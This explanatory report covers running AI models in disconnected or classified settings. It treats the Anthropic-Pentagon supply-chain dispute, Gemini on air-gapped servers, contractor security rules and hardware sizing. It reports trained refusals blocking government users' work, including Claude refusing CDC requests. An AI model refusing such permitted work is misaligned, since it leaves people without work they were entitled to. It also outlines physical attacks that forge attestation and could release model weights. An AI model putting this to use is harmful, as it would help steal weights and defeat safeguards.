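Michael was describing classified systems in general, so his figures do not show which models run at Level 6 and which at Top Secret. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an incentive to praise the replacements, so independent tests would be more convincing.

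Access to a strong model does not guarantee a useful service. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil offered this official no API, no way to build agents and no connection to email. Other users may have had more features, since the department was training sailors to build agents in July. Some of the gap comes from security restrictions, because keeping a model out of an inbox prevents it from leaking messages but also from helping to sort them.

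### What Anthropic and the department wanted

Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms still forbade two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

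The dispute began that autumn, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered similar wording for all of the department's AI services contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human control, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he was concerned that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can lawfully buy many kinds of data about Americans, and a model could combine them into a profile of each person far more cheaply than analysts could. Amodei also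 offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

The department wanted the law and its own commanders to set the limits. Understandably, it did not want to depend on a company's permission during an attack. Suppose an officer is using a model to sort drone footage and rank possible targets. If the contract bans "autonomous warfare", the officer needs to know whether a quick human approval of each target is enough to comply, and there may be no time to ask. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception.

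He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The executive had raised the question with a software vendor, and the court record does not show whether the concern was about Claude's ability, the law or ethics. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions.

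Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for the defence department. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised this wider boycott.

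The formal designation followed on March 3. It was based on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Lin took the email and Hegseth's two threats as signs that the department did not really fear sabotage. The threats are less contradictory than they seem, because the more a customer depends on a tool, the more it has to fear from a supplier it distrusts. The email is harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a company likely to sabotage its model would be no safer after signing a contract.

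### Two courts, two answers

The department had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Section 3252, on national security systems | Section 4713, the supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | Blocked the ban in March | Refused to suspend the exclusion in April |
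| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the department, September 25, by two votes to one |

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Section 3252 covers hidden acts such as planting malicious code, not a supplier's open insistence on its terms.

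The government's technical case had weakened by then. In mid-March Michael said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic explained that it had no access to running models, he wrote only about the risk from updates. The government later argued that Anthropic might supply a poisoned new version. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could do that, and that nothing in the record explained why the department's own tests would miss it. The government also accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so only its distrust of the company set Claude apart.

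The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had ample support for finding a risk under the 2018 act. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation had then left the department unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

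The wording of the two statutes explains part of the disagreement. The 2018 act covers "any person", which is broader than "an adversary" in the other statute, and it includes someone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. But the judges also weighed the same events differently. In 2025, for example, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that this was not a Claude Gov model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority in Washington saw refusals of government work as evidence that Anthropic's restrictions could affect operations.

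Both courts are partly right, because Anthropic limits Claude through both its contract and its training. The contract bans surveillance and autonomous warfare, but nothing technical enforces those bans on an isolated network. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they still apply there. The department can test for these refusals but can't try every request a soldier might make. The same is true of any other model trained to refuse certain requests.

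### Where the case stands

The exclusion under the 2018 act remains in force. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

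Lin's ruling still blocks the first designation and the government-wide ban, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. After the ruling, Michael insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right in that her court had no power over the second designation.

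Defence contractors are probably still barred from using Claude in their work for the department but free to use it elsewhere, which was the position MeriTalk described in April after the first split between the courts. Other parts of the government remained interested in Anthropic. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the defence department, and NASA had begun to deploy Anthropic's Mythos model, also in April.

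### The case for each side

The department's supporters argue that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold or condition access creates an operational risk. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A company that adds two limits this year could add a third next year, after the military has built its systems around the model.

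Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Suppliers routinely limit how customers may use their products, and a model's developer often knows best where it fails. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a government that doesn't trust a model can stop buying it. The department replied that this would not keep Claude out of products it buys from other contractors. Lin found no sign that the department had considered this problem when it made its decision, and she pointed to ordinary purchasing rules that can restrict subcontractors too.

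Anthropic says in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

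The department has a strong case for refusing a contract with limits it finds unworkable, and even Lin accepted that it may choose its suppliers freely. It is less clear whether a company that refuses a contract term should also receive a national security label that shuts it out of other firms' defence work. For now, the D.C. Circuit allows this under the 2018 act.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

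OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work hours after the department broke with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, as Anthropic had, as well as high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. According to OpenAI, the agreement tied the limits on surveillance and weapons to existing laws and department policies. Within days, the company added wording that the system would not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of Americans.

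OpenAI said it would uphold these limits partly by technical means. The department would use the models only through the cloud, so nobody could install one inside a drone. OpenAI would control its own safety checks, and its security-cleared engineers would stay involved.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He was describing a rival that had just replaced Anthropic, but the two companies' approaches do differ. Anthropic wanted to forbid certain uses even where the law might allow them. OpenAI relied more on the law as it stood at signing and on its own safeguards. If government lawyers decide that a large purchase of location data is lawful and does not count as surveillance, OpenAI's limit may not apply. OpenAI published only extracts from the contract, so outsiders cannot tell who would settle such a disagreement.

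OpenAI's approach may also give it more practical influence than Anthropic had. Anthropic could not see or block anything on the department's networks, whereas OpenAI described safety checks under its own control. The department accepted a supplier's filters in the system, although it objected to a contract that gave a supplier a veto. It may have trusted OpenAI more, or cared most about who interprets the rules.

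### What isolation leaves undecided

Isolation served its main purpose throughout the dispute, and the government produced no evidence that Anthropic had read a classified prompt or interfered with a running model. But isolation also made it nearly impossible for Anthropic to check whether users were following its limits. If an analyst had used Claude to search Americans' messages on a Top Secret network, the company would have had no log to inspect. A supplier on a classified network therefore has to trust its customer, the reverse of a hospital's position when it uses a hosted model.

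Isolation also leaves the customer dependent on the supplier for new versions. If Anthropic had stopped supplying them, the copies on the network would have kept running but gradually become outdated. The department could have refused a new version it did not trust, but could not have made a better one itself.

The department itself eventually withdrew the model, but removing it was still slow. On March 5 its chief information officer gave offices 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. Some classified work was still running on Claude on September 10, though the department has far more engineers than most buyers. Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind.

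### The turn to open-weight models

Some suppliers now offer models that agencies can keep. In June 2026 Palantir announced a system for US agencies built on Nvidia's Nemotron family of open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (2026). An agency can run the models on its own air-gapped machines, train them further on its data and own the resulting weights. The companies give mostly civilian examples, such as food safety and highways, but also present the system as suitable for classified work.

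This would remove several of the problems in the Anthropic dispute. The agency would decide when to replace the model, and could train it further to reduce refusals that get in the way of its work. A supplier can still attach conditions to a licence, so the agency should have its lawyers read it before building anything on the model.

The agency would then be responsible for any training that made the model worse or removed a useful safeguard. It would also have to accept any gap in capability between Nemotron and the best closed models, which matters to a department that wants the strongest tools available. It would still depend on Palantir, whose software manages the deployment, controls who can see which data and keeps the audit records, and could be harder to replace than the model.

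## Gemini on a disconnected server

An agency can keep its own copy of Nemotron because Nvidia has published the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret, since anyone with a copy could run the model without paying and train away its safeguards. Google nevertheless puts its closed Gemini models on machines at customers' sites. According to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*, Gemini was the first leading closed model offered this way, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not support on-premises deployment at the time.

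### Connected and air-gapped versions

Google Distributed Cloud is Google's cloud software packaged to run outside Google's own data centres. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions. The air-gapped version is fully disconnected and runs on Google-supplied hardware. The connected version runs on the customer's own hardware, and Google manages the software over the internet. Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version in August 2025, when the connected one was still in preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025).

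Both versions can be large installations, but in April 2026 Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, began offering Gemini on a single Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs, the processors that do most of a model's computing. The customer can keep the server on its own premises or in a Cirrascale data centre. According to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), the server can run fully disconnected from the internet and from Google.

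That seems to conflict with Google's manual. The Cirrascale server closely resembles the one Google specifies for its connected version, which also has eight Nvidia GPUs in a Dell machine. Google Cloud requires the connected version to have a constant internet connection, so that it can keep checking that nobody has altered the software. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the model shuts down until the connection returns, even though prompts don't need to leave the building.

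| | Google's connected version | Google's air-gapped version | Cirrascale's server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | The customer's Dell server, in an exact configuration | Supplied by Google | A Dell server that Cirrascale or the customer owns |
| Outside connection | Constant | None | None needed between updates, according to Cirrascale |
| Models | Gemini 2.5 Flash; newer Flash models in preview | Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash | "Gemini", with no version given |
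| Status | Public preview | Generally available | Preview from April 2026, with full release expected in June or July |

Cirrascale says it can deploy Gemini in connected and air-gapped environments, so it may have an arrangement with Google that the public manual doesn't cover. A buyer who needs an air gap should get Cirrascale's commitment to one in writing, then check that the server runs for a day with the network cable unplugged.

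### Encrypted memory, attestation and key release

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on an ordinary server, both the model's weights and the prompts are exposed during processing. Confidential computing protects both in hardware. The processor encrypts data before writing it to the memory chips and decrypts it only when reading it back. The model runs inside a confidential virtual machine, an isolated part of the server that the main operating system can start and stop but cannot read.

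Google needs attestation, which is proof of what software is running, as well as encrypted memory. Without attestation, a customer could start a confidential virtual machine with altered software that copied the weights to a disk. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a measurement of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one line. The processor signs a report containing the measurement with a key that only a genuine chip should have. Google can then compare the measurement with the one it expects.

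The last step is key release. In the usual design, the weights arrive at the customer's site encrypted, and the provider holds the key. The provider's key server checks the attestation report and, if the report passes, sends the key over an encrypted channel that ends inside the confidential virtual machine. The software there decrypts the weights into protected memory. The customer owns the server and can remove its disks, but the weights on them are unusable without the key.

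Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* presents the same mechanism as protection for both the weights and the customer's prompts. How much it protects each depends on where the server is. In a Cirrascale data centre, Cirrascale's staff run the machine, and the hardware keeps them from reading both a bank's prompts and Google's weights. In the bank's own building, the bank is the operator, so the hardware mainly protects Google's weights from the bank. It does little to protect the bank's prompts from Google, which wrote the software inside the sealed area. Attestation can show that the software is Google's and unaltered, but not what it does with a prompt, so the bank has to rely on the contract or on the server having no network connection through which a prompt could leave.

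The protection has to cover the GPUs as well as the main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* finds that changes to software and settings can remove most of the slowdown this protection causes on recent Nvidia chips. The server Google specifies uses H200 chips, which are older. For machines with eight H200s, Nvidia offers a mode that covers all the GPUs but leaves the links between them unencrypted for speed. If Google uses this mode, someone who tapped those links inside the machine might see parts of the computation.

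### Loading, power cuts and replacement servers

The connected version requires a lot of work from the customer before anyone can use it. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* specifies the server down to its power cords, and the customer must buy it before ordering the model. The customer also gets an attestation key from Intel, runs a test script on the machine and sends Google the results with the serial numbers of the server and its disks. A Google technician then visits to install the software. After that, staff applications send prompts to an address on the local network.

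The firewall has to let the server reach Google for management, attestation, model downloads and a "recitation check service", which presumably looks for answers that copy existing text. Google says customers can keep all their data on their premises with this product, so a buyer should ask what data the check sends.

Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that on his company's server the model exists only in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. If a thief unplugs the server, the model is erased. Users' prompts and the model's answers also disappear at the end of each session unless the customer chooses to save them.

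A power cut erases the model from memory, just as unplugging the server to steal it would, and the server then has to reload the model. According to Google's manual for the connected server, six disks are reserved for the confidential virtual machines' data. These may well hold an encrypted copy of the model, which would fit Driggers's description if only the readable copy is in memory. To restart, the server would need only the key if it has an encrypted copy, and otherwise the whole model. A buyer with no outside connection should ask how the server would get the key or the model, and should test a restart before relying on the machine.

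Driggers also said that if someone tampers with the confidential computing, the server turns itself off, records the violation and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. This is reasonable protection for Google's weights, but a false alarm could leave a hospital without its model for days and send a machine that has handled patient data out of the building.

The server can get a new version of Gemini by connecting briefly to Google over a private line. Customers who can never allow a connection get a replacement server with the new model already installed, and Cirrascale unplugs and erases the old one. These customers should keep prompts, settings and past conversations on a separate system so they don't lose them in the exchange. A bank that needs time to test the new version could ask Cirrascale to deliver the new server a month before removing the old one. It should also ask to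 keep the old disks rather than rely on Cirrascale to erase them. Google's parts list for the connected version includes a Dell service that lets customers keep their drives.

In the connected version, Google manages the software and the customer maintains the hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. During the preview, customers report problems through an issue tracker for Google's partners, and the *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) warn that loading a model may intermittently fail. A disconnected server is harder to support because no engineer can log in from outside. Either an engineer visits, or the customer's staff copy out the error logs and check that they contain no confidential text.

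Google can switch off Gemini on a connected server within about half an hour by ending the exchange of attestation messages, whereas Anthropic cannot switch off Claude on classified networks. Keeping a connected server on its own premises therefore gives a buyer little protection against the supplier withdrawing the model, as happened to Fable 5 on Amazon.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken this kind of protection several times since 2025, mostly with a small circuit board called an interposer, which fits between the server's processor and a memory module.

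In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, The Hacker News (2025) reported. They built an interposer for less than $1,000 that recorded traffic to DDR5 memory, the type in current servers. The recordings let them extract secret keys, including the attestation keys of fully updated Intel machines. An attacker with an attestation key can sign a false report that a program is running under protection. The researchers also used the keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection. The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, according to Briefly's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

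Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, works only on the older DDR4 memory. It makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so the attacker can reach protected data through the second address. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks largely to one weakness. The processor always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text, so an observer can tell when a value repeats and gradually work out secrets from the pattern. A software update can't fix this, because the processor's encryption hardware has to change.

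DDRop, the attack that matters most for Google's weights, uses an interposer that De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (*DDRop*, 2026) built from $159 worth of parts. The interposer makes the memory silently discard a write, so the processor goes on using the old value. The processor cannot detect this, because the old encrypted data still decrypts correctly. On Intel's system, the researchers used the attack to read a protected machine's memory, although only in Intel's default mode. They also started their own virtual machine with software of their choice and gave it the measurement of a trusted one, which worked even in Intel's stronger mode. The attacker has to control the server's software and needs one brief visit to install the interposer.

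The server Google specifies has Intel processors, DDR5 memory and Nvidia GPUs, the technologies these researchers attacked, though none of them reported testing Google's product. In principle, a dishonest customer could start altered software that presents the measurement of Google's software, pass attestation and receive the key to the weights. Driggers's lockout might not help, because DDRop hides the missing write from the processor. Google presumably knows about the risk, since one of its researchers worked on DDRop.

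After TEE.fail, AMD said it planned no fix because physical attacks are outside what its product is meant to stop, and Intel took the same position. That is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where, as *TEE Anchor* notes, an attacker would find it hard to install anything, but it doesn't help Google much when the server is in a customer's building and the customer can reach the hardware at any time. The customer's own data is less exposed there, because the customer decides who enters the room. A customer that leaves its server with Cirrascale depends on Cirrascale's guards and technicians instead.

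Some attacks work even when the server is in a locked room. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD processors that lets an attacker who controls the server's software read protected memory or forge attestation reports. Google's server uses Intel chips, so this attack does not apply to it. Attestation also has a weakness that does not depend on broken hardware, because it shows which software is running but not where. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar had found ways to exploit this. A client can check a genuine server and then unknowingly send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The risk is lower for staff who connect to a server in their own building over their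 own cable than for customers who connect to one in a distant data centre.

### What the defence department has approved

The air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud has a provisional authorization at Impact Level 6, which covers information up to Secret. Palmer (2025), in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance achieve DoD Impact Level*, announced the authorization in May 2025 for both the data-centre version and an appliance in a rugged case that soldiers can carry. It does not extend to the connected version on a customer's own Dell server, so a defence contractor cannot assume that it covers Cirrascale's version.

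Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed on April 20, 2026, lists "Gemini Pro" and "Gemini Flash" among the approved services, without version numbers. An agency can't tell from this list whether it would get a model from 2025 or a much newer one, so it has to ask. The list also still includes managed Oracle databases and a database called AlloyDB Omni, but according to the *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.16.2 release notes* (2026), Google will discontinue both as separate managed services by June 29, 2027. An agency that built a new system around either would have to move it almost immediately.

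The models on customers' sites are probably at least a generation behind Google's best. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon for its commercial cloud in September 2026. Forrester's *Google Cloud Next 2026* (2026) reported support for Gemini 3 on Distributed Cloud in April, and Dell promised Gemini 3 Flash on its newer servers in the second half of the year. The manual for the connected H200 server lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the label "128k". This suggests a limit of about 128,000 tokens (pieces of words) per request, while the commercial version accepts about a million. Driggers told VentureBeat that customers get "full blown Gemini" with nothing missing, which seems to conflict with the manual, so a buyer should have the exact version and its limits written into the order.

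Some customers may prefer an older model. On December 1, 2026, Google announced upcoming retirements and automatic rerouting affecting Gemini 2.5 models in its commercial API, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. A bank that has spent months testing Gemini 2.5 Flash might be glad to keep it on a disconnected server, if Google agrees to license and support it there.

### Prices and customers

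Cirrascale sells access per user, per token or for a flat fee that covers unlimited use of a server. Customers can also buy the hardware and pay only for the service. The minimum is one whole server, because Cirrascale doesn't share a server between customers. Driggers said that a private installation bought directly from Google requires a much larger commitment. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* also describes a single licence per server with unlimited use. Neither Cirrascale nor Dell advertises a price, and Cirrascale asks buyers on its product page to talk to an expert.

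The known customers are large organisations. SiliconANGLE names three Singapore government technology agencies, the Japanese telecoms company KDDI and Liquid C2 as early adopters of Gemini on Distributed Cloud. At the time, one of the Singapore agencies was still describing what the product "will allow" it to do. Samsung SDS has since said that it uses Gemini on Distributed Cloud to predict when factory machines will need maintenance, but its statement appears in Google's own announcement and includes no measurements. Cirrascale named no customers when it launched its server, but Driggers expected major banks to start buying towards the end of 2026.

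The most detailed account of real use is Najmi and Kobuke (2025), *Google Distributed Cloud at the edge powers U.S. Air Force Mobility Guardian*, which describes the US Air Force taking the portable appliance to an exercise in Guam in July 2025. Airmen used it without a network connection to transcribe speech, translate and summarise text, and get repair advice drawn from hundreds of pages of technical manuals. The appliance can hold Secret data, but the messaging platform in the exercise ran at Level 2, for information of low sensitivity. Najmi and Kobuke work for Google and report no failures or error rates, so the exercise is better evidence that the equipment runs in the field than that its answers were good.

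### Why one server may be too much

The single server suits an organisation that has hundreds or thousands of users, must keep its prompts on a machine it controls and wants Gemini in particular. Examples include a large bank or a ministry in a country where Google has no data centre. Speed is also predictable because no other customer uses the GPUs, and Cirrascale's software lets the buyer give some staff priority during working hours. If a European buyer keeps the disconnected server at its own site, Google holds none of its prompts for a US court to demand. The buyer would lose some of that advantage if Cirrascale, also an American company, hosted the machine.

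The server is too large for a firm of 20 people. Servers with eight H200s typically cost several hundred thousand dollars, not including any licence for Gemini. The one Google specifies weighs 113 kilograms and can draw 11 kilowatts, several times what an ordinary office socket supplies, and it needs enough cooling to remove the heat. If it drew half of that power on average, it would use about 48,000 kilowatt-hours a year, costing around $7,200 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

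The server would also sit idle most of the time. If each of the firm's 20 employees sent 50 requests a day and each request took ten seconds, the server could answer all 1,000 in under three hours, even one at a time, and it can handle many at once. But the firm would have no spare if the server broke. The hardware support in Google's parts list includes a technician visit on the next business day, so the firm would need another way to work until then. Most firms of this size would do better to compare a hosted service with a smaller open-weight model, which can run on much cheaper hardware.

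## A small defence contractor: hosted service or open-weight model

Suppose a company of 30 people makes aircraft parts for the US military. Its engineers work from drawings and specifications that count as controlled unclassified information (CUI). They want a language model to compare versions of a specification, draft inspection reports and write programs for the machine tools. The company could buy a certified hosted service, rent a private server, or run an open-weight model in its own building. The same security rules apply in all three cases, but the choice affects how much of the work of meeting them the company must do itself.

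### The rules for contractors

The company's contract includes DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause from the defence department's purchasing regulation. The clause requires the company to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements for organisations outside the government that hold CUI. For example, the company must use multi-factor login, keep logs that trace actions to individual users, and erase disks before throwing them away. The clause also requires it to report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it.

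The department checks this through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, which has three levels. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements and covers non-public contract information that is less sensitive than CUI. A company with CUI on its computers needs Level 2, which includes all 110 requirements. Level 3 adds 24 more for high-priority programmes.

According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, a Level 2 company currently assesses itself every three years, enters the result in a government database, and affirms each year that it still complies. A company that scores at least 88 out of 110 can get a conditional status and then has 180 days to close the remaining gaps, although it must meet a few critical requirements before it gets that status. A company without a current system security plan, which describes its systems and how they meet each requirement, gets no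 score.

Outside assessors were due to start checking many Level 2 companies on November 10, 2026, in the second phase of CMMC. On July 13, the Department of War suspended that phase, citing "prohibitive compliance costs" in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that defence contracts may now require only self-assessments, and that officials must remove outside assessments from existing contracts. The government can still inspect selected companies itself.

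Assessors were also scarce. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts only 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. It reports the department's estimate that a first outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, including about $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration puts the total cost of compliance at up to $594,000, but much of that would pay for security measures that contractors have been required to have since 2017.

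The department's review was supposed to take 60 days. In late October its task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). *CMMC Pause*, by Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services, says the options include a narrower restart of Phase II and a move to the third revision of NIST SP 800-171. The department had approved neither, so the second revision still applies.

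The pause offers the company limited relief because its own statements now carry more legal weight. Ramish and Prince warn in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (2026) that the pause may increase exposure under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a contractor that makes false claims for payment. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* cites settlements of $4.6 million by MORSE Corp and $875,000 by Georgia Tech Research Corporation, and notes that a contractor can be liable for a false certification even if no breach occurs.

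Many contractors overrate their own compliance. CSIS reports that when the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022, all ten were violating the NIST standards. Larger contractors therefore have good reason to keep asking subcontractors for outside certificates. Most respondents to an October survey already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

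### Three ways to run the model

A hosted cloud service that stores, processes or transmits controlled unclassified information (CUI) for a contractor must meet FedRAMP's Moderate requirements, now called Class C, or an equivalent standard. Crowell & Moring's *No Longer Cloudy* (2024) explains that a provider without FedRAMP approval can qualify through an outside assessment showing that it meets the whole Moderate baseline. According to the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), encrypting the data first does not remove the requirement, because encrypted CUI is still CUI.

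OpenAI's and Perplexity's certified products are at this level, Claude in Amazon's government cloud is above it, and Gemini for Government is below it. The department's guidance on equivalence dates from 2023, before FedRAMP created the 20x route that OpenAI and Perplexity used. A 20x Class C certificate probably satisfies the clause, but the company should ask its contracting officer to confirm this in writing. It should also ask whether the provider sells the certified version to contractors and accepts the clause's incident-reporting duties.

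Export controls also cover many drawings of military parts, and letting a foreign engineer see one can count as an export. FedRAMP does not require a provider's staff to be US citizens or permanent residents, so if the company handles such drawings, its contract needs to require this.

**A rented private server.** The company rents a machine in someone else's data centre and runs an open-weight model on it. The FedRAMP rule may still apply. The Department of Defense divides outside companies that handle CUI into cloud and non-cloud providers. If the company rents processors by the hour through a website, it is almost certainly using a cloud service, which must meet FedRAMP Moderate. AWS gives its customers the same advice about encrypted CUI.

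If the company instead puts its own server in a locked cage and the data centre supplies only space, power and cooling, the data centre is probably not a cloud provider. A non-cloud provider that handles CUI does not need its own CMMC assessment, but its services become part of the company's assessment. The company then has to show who can enter the cage and who holds the keys.

If the company runs an open-weight model on its own server, no outside cloud handles the prompts, so it needs no FedRAMP-certified model provider. But the server becomes part of the system that the company assesses, and the 110 requirements apply to it. The server must meet the applicable CMMC requirements before an engineer can scan in even a paper drawing for the model to read.

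### How much memory a model needs

A model runs well only if its parameters fit in fast memory, normally the memory of the GPUs. The rule is:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often train models with 16 bits per parameter and then round each parameter to about four bits, which saves three-quarters of the memory and usually reduces quality only slightly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, has 117 billion parameters and stores most of them in a four-bit format. Each group of 32 parameters shares an eight-bit scaling number, which adds a quarter of a bit per parameter. At 4.25 bits per parameter, the model needs about 62 GB of memory (117 × 4.25 ÷ 8).

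Several newer models are far larger. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, gives the sizes of three that developers released or previewed in July. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, like the one Google specifies for Gemini, has 1,128 GB of GPU memory.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4.25 bits | Memory at 8 bits | Hardware needed at 4.25 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 62 GB | 117 GB | One 80 GB GPU |
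| Inkling | 975 billion | 518 GB | 975 GB | Six 96 GB GPUs |
| Qwen 3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 1,275 GB | 2,400 GB | More than eight H200s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,488 GB | 2,800 GB | More than eight H200s |

Rounding Kimi K3's weights to three bits would shrink the model to 1,050 GB, just small enough for the eight-chip server, but would probably make its answers worse. A 30-person company could hardly justify buying that server, so the largest open-weight models are not a practical option for it.

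The model also needs working memory, mostly for the key/value tensors it produces as it processes text. For gpt-oss-120b, these take about 37 kilobytes per token, or 3.7 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. A single 80 GB GPU has 18 GB left after loading the model, enough for four such conversations at once. Two 96 GB GPUs have 130 GB left, enough for about 35, although the software that runs the model uses some of that memory.

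The same rule can be used to estimate the largest model that a given set of hardware can hold. If the company buys two 96 GB GPUs and reserves a fifth of their memory for conversations, it has about 154 GB for the model. At 4.25 bits per parameter, that is enough for about 290 billion parameters (154 × 8 ÷ 4.25). The company can compare this figure with the total number of parameters that a developer publishes for each new model. It should not use the much smaller "active" number that developers often also advertise, which counts only the parameters used for any one token, because all the parameters have to be in memory.

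### What the server costs

Suppose the server, with two 96 GB GPUs, costs $40,000 and lasts 36 months. The company should replace the assumed price with a current quote.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | $40,000 ÷ 36 | $1,111 |
| Power | 1.5 kilowatts × 730 hours × $0.15 | $164 |
| Administration | 20 hours × $80 | $1,600 |
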